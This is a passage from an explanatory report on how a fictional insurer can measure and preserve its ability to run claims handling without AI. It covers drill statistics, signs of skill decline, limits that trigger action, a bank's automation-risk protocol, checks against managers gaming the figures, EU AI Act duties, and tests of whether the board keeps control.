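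Comparisons between years are even less certain. A team that passed three drills out of five last year and all five this year may not have improved. If the eight passes and two failures were divided between the two years at random, both failures would fall in the first year 22% of the time. The insurer can learn more from so few drills by recording how long each team took and how many claims it settled, as well as whether it passed.

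### Two drills that stopped early

Recovery times are harder to summarize when some drills end before the team reaches the floor. Suppose the complaints team has held five drills. It reached the floor after 10, 20 and 40 hours in three of them, and observers stopped the other two at 24 and 48 hours. If the insurer drops the unfinished drills, the median is 20 hours, which is too optimistic because both of those drills ran past 20 hours without reaching the floor.

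In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Kaplan and Meier showed how to use unfinished observations. In one example, their method estimates that 12.7% of items on test last two years. Ignoring the items still working when observation ended would give 1.8%, which they call "an absurd result".

Their method goes through the drills in order of how long they lasted. Each time a team reaches the floor, the method calculates what share of the drills still running at that moment continued past it, then multiplies the previous estimate by that share. A drill stopped before its team reaches the floor leaves the estimate unchanged but is not counted in the next calculation.

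| Hours | Event | Drills running until then | Share continuing | Estimated share still below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Floor reached | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 20 | Floor reached | 4 | 3/4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 24 | Drill stopped | 3 | – | 0.60 |
| 40 | Floor reached | 2 | 1/2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 48 | Drill stopped | 1 | – | 0.30 |

The median is 40 hours, the first time at which the estimate is 0.50 or lower. This is twice what the insurer would get by dropping the unfinished drills.

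Forty hours is a cautious estimate. If the drill that stopped at 24 hours had continued, the team might have reached the floor at 30, and the median of the five would then have been 30. The estimate can change only at a time when a team was seen to reach the floor, and none was between 20 and 40 hours. The estimates are also rough because there were so few drills. The estimated chance of reaching the floor within 40 hours is 70%, with a standard error of 24 percentage points.

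The estimate cannot continue past 48 hours, when the last drill stopped, so the insurer has no ordinary average to report. Kaplan and Meier describe an average that counts each observation only up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 48 hours, it is:

10 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 32.4 hours

They advise giving the share that remains at the limit beside it, which here is 30%.

The method also assumes that the reason a drill stops is unrelated to how long the team would have taken. This holds if a storm stops the drill, but not if the drill stops because of too many errors or a growing backlog. In that case the team was probably struggling, and the estimate will be too optimistic. The insurer can't detect this problem from the times alone, so it must record why each drill stopped. It can also calculate the worst case. If neither stopped team would ever have reached the floor, the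 median would still be 40 hours, but the chance of reaching the floor by then would be 60% instead of 70%.

### A decline too slow to see in one year

Before the insurer had AI, its handlers closed an average of 20 claims a day by hand. It has since tested 10 people a year with the AI switched off.

| Test | Claims per handler per day | Change since the previous test | Change since the baseline |
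|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | – | – |
| Year 1 | 18 | −2 | −2 |
| Year 2 | 17 | −1 | −3 |
| Year 3 | 15 | −2 | −5 |

Individual results vary, with a standard deviation of 4 claims. If the baseline also came from 10 people, and each test used different people, the standard error of the difference between two tests is:

4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.8

By the usual 95% standard, a difference must exceed about 1.96 times this, or 3.5 claims, to be statistically significant. None of the yearly changes is that large, so a manager who compared each test only with the one before could truthfully report "no significant change" three years in a row. But the total fall of 5 claims is significant, and the true fall probably lies between 1.5 and 8.5 claims.

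The decline affects how many handlers the insurer needs. If each handler processed 20 claims a day, the insurer could meet its floor with 38 handlers on the roster instead of 50.

Fitting a straight line to all four results uses more of the data than comparing the first with the last. The line falls by 1.6 claims a year, with a standard error of about 0.6, which also suggests a real decline. The insurer should choose its comparison before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough pairs of years will find a large difference by chance.

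A larger baseline would have given an earlier warning. If the insurer had tested 40 people before introducing AI, a difference of 2.8 claims in a later test of 10 would have been enough to detect a change, so the fall of 3 in the second year would have stood out. Testing the same people every year also helps, because differences between fast and slow handlers no longer blur the comparison. The insurer can also use such tests to estimate how quickly skills fade. But people leave, so the insurer needs to replace some of the test group each year.

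### Changes that look like a loss of skill

Gan and Gan warn that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases. For example, a drop from 20 claims a day to 15 could come entirely from a higher share of complex claims. If a simple claim takes 16 minutes, a complex one takes 48, and a quarter of claims are complex, the average is 24 minutes and a handler can close 20 in an eight-hour day. If half the claims are complex, the average rises to 32 minutes, and the same handler closes 15 with the same skill and effort.

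The mix could easily change this much if the AI settled simple claims by itself and the yearly test drew on the claims left for people. A test with a fixed mix of claims from the bank avoids the problem. The insurer should still report simple and complex claims separately, because assessors may be getting worse at only one kind.

Staff turnover can produce a similar effect. Suppose that six of the 10 people in the third yearly test worked at the insurer before AI and average 17 claims a day, while the four newcomers average 12. The team's average is 15, which is 5 below the baseline, but the veterans' average has fallen by only 3. Even that figure may be misleading if the veterans who left were faster or slower than those who stayed.

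Practice can also hide a decline. If the claims team repeats the same drill every spring, it will learn where the planted errors are and which manager to telephone. Under NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2016), inspectors check that a nuclear plant has not used the scenario for an emergency exercise in a drill during the previous two years, and that the opening conditions don't give participants obvious clues to what will fail.

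To compare each drill with the last, the insurer should keep the length, the number of claims and the permitted tools the same, but change the individual claims, the date and any planted faults. It can also compare teams that repeat a drill every year with teams doing one for the first time. If the repeat teams have improved from 72 hours to 40 but first-time teams still take about 72, the repeat teams have probably learned the drill, and the insurer as a whole is no better prepared.

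Results from real interruptions belong in a separate series from drill results. As Gan and Gan note, a change of system or a run of difficult work can cause both an interruption and poor performance, so a bad result during an outage doesn't necessarily mean that skills have declined since the last drill.

### A schedule for the measurements

AI dependencies can change with any software update, whereas skills fade more slowly and take longer to test. The insurer could therefore use this schedule:

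| How often | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | AI dependencies, functions that the loss of one provider would stop, practice days, qualified people and trainees |
| Every year | Unaided tests, and a one-day live test of each of the 32 functions with a manual counterpart |
| Every year | Timed drills of the same four functions |
| Over four years | Timed drills of the other 28 functions, seven a year, and tests of the plans for the eight functions without a manual counterpart, two a year |

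That makes 11 timed drills a year. The four fixed functions should be the ones whose loss would do the most harm, and the insurer should choose them before it knows how well their teams perform. After four years, the insurer will have four results for each fixed function, enough to notice a large change. It will have only one result for each of the other 28, which shows how the team performed but not whether it is improving.

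The current rule in the eCFR similarly requires US nuclear plants to exercise their emergency plans every two years, hold drills in between, vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle and record what each exercise contained. NRC inspectors look for some elements in every exercise, such as communications and calling in staff. They look for others at least once in the cycle, such as staffing the response between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m. The insurer might likewise hold at least one drill on a weekend and one without its usual manager in each four-year cycle.

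The right interval between drills is open to dispute. According to the NRC, the Virginia Electric Power Company asked in 1992 to hold exercises every two years instead of every year, while taking other steps to stay prepared in between. A commenter quoted by NRC (1996) objected that a two-year gap "will lessen proficiency". The insurer can collect better evidence than this opinion by comparing teams whose last drill was one, two or four years ago.

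### Early warnings and late ones

The insurer needed three years of tests to be sure that its handlers had slowed down. Safety specialists distinguish leading indicators, which change before safety does, from lagging indicators, which change afterwards. *Developing process safety indicators* (HSE, 2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator for chemical plants and other hazardous sites, includes examples of both.

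The insurer's earliest warnings are drops in hiring and practice, because their effects appear later. If it stops taking on trainees, it may not run short of qualified people for years. If claims handlers stop spending two days every 90 days working without AI, their test scores may not fall noticeably until the following year or later. Another early sign is a rise in the number of dependencies that could each stop a function if lost, unless the rise comes from a more thorough search.

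Unaided test scores fall only after people have lost some skill, but the insurer can still retrain them before an interruption. A slower drill may likewise show that experts have left or that access has lapsed. The backlog and wrong decisions in a real interruption appear last, when they are already harming customers.

Early indicators, such as practice days, are easier to collect but weaker evidence, so the insurer should check whether they predict later scores. If the handlers who practised least in one year score as well as the others in the next, the number of practice days gives little warning. If everyone's practice days hold steady while scores fall, the insurer should look at what people do on those days.

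## Setting limits, checking the figures and acting on them

The fictional insurer can now track its readiness from year to year, but this protects customers only if managers act on bad results. The insurer should decide in advance how it will respond to each result. Managers who wait until they see a result will be tempted to explain it away, especially when the remedy is expensive.

### A decision for each measure

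The insurer might set these limits:

| Measure | Result that breaches the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tested manual procedures | An urgent function has no valid test | Add no more AI to that function until staff pass two live tests in a row |
| Time to manual operation | The claims team takes more than 48 hours to reach its floor | Fix the slowest stage and repeat the drill within three months |
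| Unaided tests | The team catches fewer than 50% of invalid claims at a false-alarm rate of 5% | Raise practice from two days in every 90 to four |
| Coverage ratio | It is below 1.0, or will be within a year | Requalify lapsed assessors, then hire |
| AI dependencies | Losing one provider would stop more than one function | Move a function to another provider, or test a manual procedure for it |

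The claims team's 72 hours would exceed the time limit. The build-up from the first finished claim to 600 a day was by far the slowest stage, so calling people in faster would barely help. The team would need more practice, or more people at the start.

A limit must leave enough time for the remedy to work. If the coverage ratio is falling by 0.05 a quarter and new handlers take four quarters to qualify, the insurer has to start hiring when the ratio is still 1.2.

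The first limit requires two passes because a team that fails half its tests has a 50% chance of passing one but only a 25% chance of passing two in a row.

A breach should stop new automation rather than the AI already in use, because switching off existing systems would cause the interruption the insurer is not ready for. If the board has good reason to allow an exception, it should record the reason, set an end date and count the exception in its yearly figures, because limits that are waived after every breach have no effect.

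### One combined score

Checking 40 AI-dependent functions against five limits could produce 200 results, so the board may prefer a single score. *When Not to Automate*, a protocol from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, shows what a combined score can do and where it can mislead.

Under the protocol, a company assesses a job before automating it. The expected net benefit of automation must be at least 15%. The job then gets four risk scores from 0 to 1, for lost knowledge, lost resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to trust. If the score for knowledge or resilience reaches 0.70, a person continues to do the job. If the regulation score reaches 0.70, AI does the work under human supervision. If the trust score reaches 0.70, AI assists but a person decides.

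A job that clears every limit must also have a weighted average below 0.60. The best argument for a combined score is that a job can pass each limit separately and still have four moderate weaknesses. A job that scored 0.65 on all four risks, for example, would clear every limit but fail on the average.

Resilience has its own formula:

RR = 0.35·RC + 0.35·AD + 0.30·CR

RR stands for resilience reduction, and a higher score means more risk. The other terms are:

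- **RC (recovery):** half depends on whether a manual backup exists, and half on how long the organization can tolerate downtime, up to 48 hours.
- **AD (adversarial):** 60% depends on whether the job detects new kinds of threat, and 40% on the share of cases that go to a human for a decision.
- **CR (correlation):** the number of automated systems that depend on the job, divided by five, with a maximum of 1.

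The protocol rescales RC and AD so that they also run from 0 to 1.

One example is a loan-approval job with no manual fallback. The bank can tolerate 24 hours of downtime, the job detects no new threats, 20% of cases go to a human, and three automated systems depend on it:

0.35 × 0.64 + 0.35 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.60 ≈ 0.61

The job therefore passes the resilience test even though the bank has no way to do it manually. A similar job in the UK would fail the regulatory test with a score of 0.85, so a person would supervise the AI, but that person might not be able to replace it.

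Changing one answer at a time shows how much each matters.

| Loan-approval job | RR |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.61 |
| With a manual fallback | 0.51 |
| Without a fallback, but the job detects new threats | 0.44 |
| Without a fallback, and with no tolerance for downtime | 0.73 |

A manual fallback lowers the score by only 0.10, and an untested one counts as much as one that staff have tested. Without a fallback, the job would fail only if the bank could tolerate no more than about six hours of downtime. Detecting new threats lowers the score by 0.17, which seems backwards. If people in the job now catch new kinds of fraud, automating the job would presumably make the bank less resilient.

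Averaging across functions can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose the insurer scores ten urgent functions from 0 to 100. Nine score 90, but the tenth, finding temporary housing for customers, scores 0 because nobody could resume it. The average is 81. If the other nine improved to 95, the average would rise to 85.5, even though the insurer still couldn't find housing for anyone. If the board wants one number, it should use the lowest score and name the function it belongs to.

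The protocol also triggers a warning when a company automates at least 80% of a process's working time, unless the law requires human review at some step. For example, a loan process might have five steps of equal length. Automating all five triggers the warning. If the law requires a person to supervise one of them, the automated share falls to 80%, which still meets the threshold, but the exception removes the warning. The supervisor is meant to give the bank a way to recover, but may not be able to if they have only ever approved the AI's proposals.

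Working time is also a poor guide to dependence. A handler who processes 15 claims a day spends 32 minutes on each. If AI did only a four-minute check of the policy, that would be 12.5% of the time, far below the warning level. But if nobody else could do the check, losing the AI would stop every claim.

The weights come from a consensus of experts inside the laboratory, not from data on what happened after companies automated jobs, and they are not official Santander policy. The laboratory had begun to compare the protocol with past decisions but had no results when it published the paper in July 2026. It also had not measured whether two analysts would answer the questions about a job the same way.

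The protocol's projections of future scores assume that the risk to knowledge rises by 0.03 a year but the risk to resilience falls by 0.02, partly because AI becomes more reliable. Yet in Gan and Gan's model, more reliable AI can lead an organization to keep less human skill in reserve for an interruption.

The insurer could still follow the protocol in setting separate limits, each with its own consequence, and in keeping a signed and dated record of every change to a weight or limit.

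### How figures improve when ability does not

Managers whose bonuses depend on a figure may look for the easiest way to improve it. The insurer can check for the methods they are most likely to use.

| How the figure improves | Check |
|---|---|
| Managers call failed drills "rehearsals" and leave them out | Register every drill with an outsider before it starts, and report all registered drills |
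| Managers split a tested function into several, or reclassify an untested one | Use the list of functions from the start of the year |
| Assessors use AI on their practice days | Compare practice days with network records, and observe a random few |
| Staff study intensively just before a test | Retest some of them without warning a few weeks later |
| An analyst changes the answers on a scoring form until the result is acceptable | Have two people score separately, and keep every version |
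| A manager lowers the service floor before a drill | Require approval from outside the department, and recalculate earlier drills |

For example, if the insurer split one tested function into five, its tested share would rise from 40% (16 of 40) to 45% (20 of 44). *When Not to Automate* warns of "outcome-shopping", in which an institution adjusts the settings until the protocol supports a decision it has already made to cut costs.

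Some figures mislead even when nobody is being dishonest. Gan and Gan point out that counting course hours or requiring people to click a button does not show that they have learned anything. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, discuss a similar criticism, that people may think completing an ethics checklist guarantees that they have met the requirement.

Surprise retests are the most general check because they work even if nobody knows how a figure was improved. Suppose four of the 16 functions that passed at the insurer would fail if tested again. Retesting five of the 16 at random would expose at least one of the four 82% of the time, and retesting eight would do so 96% of the time. Someone outside the departments concerned should choose the functions and run the tests.

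### When AI keeps the records or grades the drills

An insurer that uses AI to record practice days, map its dependencies or mark unaided tests could lose the resulting figures along with the AI, just when managers need the list of qualified people. If the insurer switched the AI off because it distrusted the AI's results, it would have to distrust those figures too.

Marking the test with AI can also give higher scores to people who agree with the AI. If the AI is wrong about 10% of test claims, an assessor who decides every claim correctly would score 90%, while one who has learned to make the same mistakes as the AI would score 100%. People should therefore agree on the correct answers before the test, without seeing the AI's answers. They should work from the original policies because, as Gan and Gan note, a human reviewer and an AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference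 material.

Once a year, someone who works for neither the claims team nor the AI department should recalculate every figure with all AI switched off. This person needs the staff rotas, test answers, drill logs, supplier contracts and an ordinary spreadsheet. To check the dependency map, they should follow a few claims from first call to payment and compare what they find with the AI's version. If they cannot reproduce a figure, the board should treat it as unverified and not use it to justify more automation.

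The Santander protocol follows part of this advice. It calculates scores with fixed formulas, so the same answers always give the same result. It uses language models only to divide a process into tasks and to explain the decision afterwards. But if a model leaves out a task, that task gets no score unless the person reviewing the list notices.

### The cost of readiness and the alternatives

Two practice days in every 90 come to about eight days a year for each of the insurer's 50 assessors, or 400 working days. A five-day drill with 40 handlers takes another 200, and a one-day live test takes 40. That makes 640 working days a year for claims, or nearly three full-time jobs. The insurer loses less working time than this because assessors still settle real claims on practice days and in the live test, though more slowly than with AI.

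The insurer could judge whether readiness is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the loss it would prevent. Suppose readiness costs $250,000 a year and would save $5 million in a 30-day interruption. It would pay for itself if the chance of such an interruption were more than 5% a year. But that chance is hard to estimate from a few years of outages. Gan and Gan note that setting a fixed minimum level of skill avoids this problem, since the organization does not have to estimate how likely an interruption is.

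In their model, such a minimum raises costs by 15% for the organization with the best checker. That organization then spends 0.807 per period on training, practice and errors, a third less than the 1.203 spent by one with a middling checker. These costs are simulated, but they suggest that better AI could save enough to pay for the skill needed to work without it.

An organization may leave harm to others out of its calculation. If the organization with the middling checker bore only 30% of the harm from its errors, it would keep less skill and catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed. Similarly, an insurer that counted only its own losses would spend too little on protecting its customers.

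*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models another cost. Keeping a worker involved when the AI performs better reduces output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. Other employers also value that skill, so an insurer may pay for a worker's practice and then lose the worker to a competitor.

Manual capacity is not always the best protection. Gan and Gan find no general reason to maximize the human share of work and judge each option by how much protection it can provide in time. If AI is unavailable for three hours, the insurer can postpone everything except urgent claims. If one provider fails for three days, a backup AI from a provider with separate hosting may be cheaper and faster than calling in 40 people. Outside assessors could help in a 30-day loss if they arrived before the backlog reached its limit. But if the board distrusts all its AI, a backup model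 does not help, and a safe stop gives only limited time. The insurer should therefore spend most of its training budget on urgent functions in which AI makes judgements the board might one day want to stop.

### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output, decide not to use them, and halt them "in a safe state". A claims system that halted safely would meet this last requirement even if claims then went unpaid.

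The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The AI Act can therefore force an organization to stop using its AI without first requiring proof that people can take over the work. Gan and Gan point out that it also does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify their competence for a period without AI.

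These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment and credit assessment. For AI in products covered by separate EU safety rules, such as medical devices, AI Act Documents' *Article 26* gives a date of 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but the regulation now only requires them to take measures to support that understanding. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, reported that the European standard on human oversight was still under development in December 2025.

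The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling home or car claims, so the fictional insurer's claims assistant may fall outside these duties. Financial firms meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

Financial resilience rules focus on the service rather than the AI. UK firms must stay within their impact tolerances whatever has failed. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their technology continuity plans at least once a year and to maintain tested exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. However, a firm could plan to leave one AI provider by moving to another, without preparing anyone to do the work by hand.

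None of these rules requires an organization to report its time to manual operation, its share of tested manual procedures or its number of qualified people. The EU's supplier register covers part of the dependency count, but not each step on a critical path. An insurer might still give its supervisor these measures as evidence that it could stay within its tolerances.

### What a worsening trend says about human control

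Suppose that over five years the insurer's tested share falls from 40% to 25%, its coverage ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and its time to manual operation rises from 72 hours to ten days. These changes would show that returning the work to people has become harder, but not that people have stopped directing the insurer.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation as disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way to reverse it. They describe a path in which people hand over authority, their influence erodes, and they finally lose any realistic way to restore it, and they require separate evidence for each step. The insurer's figures mainly concern its ability to reverse the delegation. The figures may also have worsened for a harmless reason, such as the insurer replacing some manual methods with fixed-rule software that works without AI.

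The insurer's own decisions would be more direct evidence. It should record each time someone with authority wanted to restrict, change or switch off an AI system, what happened, and why. If the board left a suspect system running three times because switching it off would have stopped claims processing, dependence has already narrowed the board's choices. If it switched the system off once and customers still received their payments, that is good evidence that it kept control, at least over that system.

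The board might not be in control even if the figures are good. The claims team might pass every drill while no one is sure who is allowed to order the AI switched off. The directors might learn about errors only from reports written by the same AI. Or they might know about a fault and have the authority to act, but hesitate because switching off the AI would raise costs and reduce their bonuses.

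The insurer can test the board as well as the claims team. Observers could put evidence of a simulated fault among the papers for an ordinary meeting, then record whether the directors notice it, who takes responsibility and how long they take to decide. In a real case, the AI would settle another 1,000 claims each day until the board decided, and the team would have to recheck them all.
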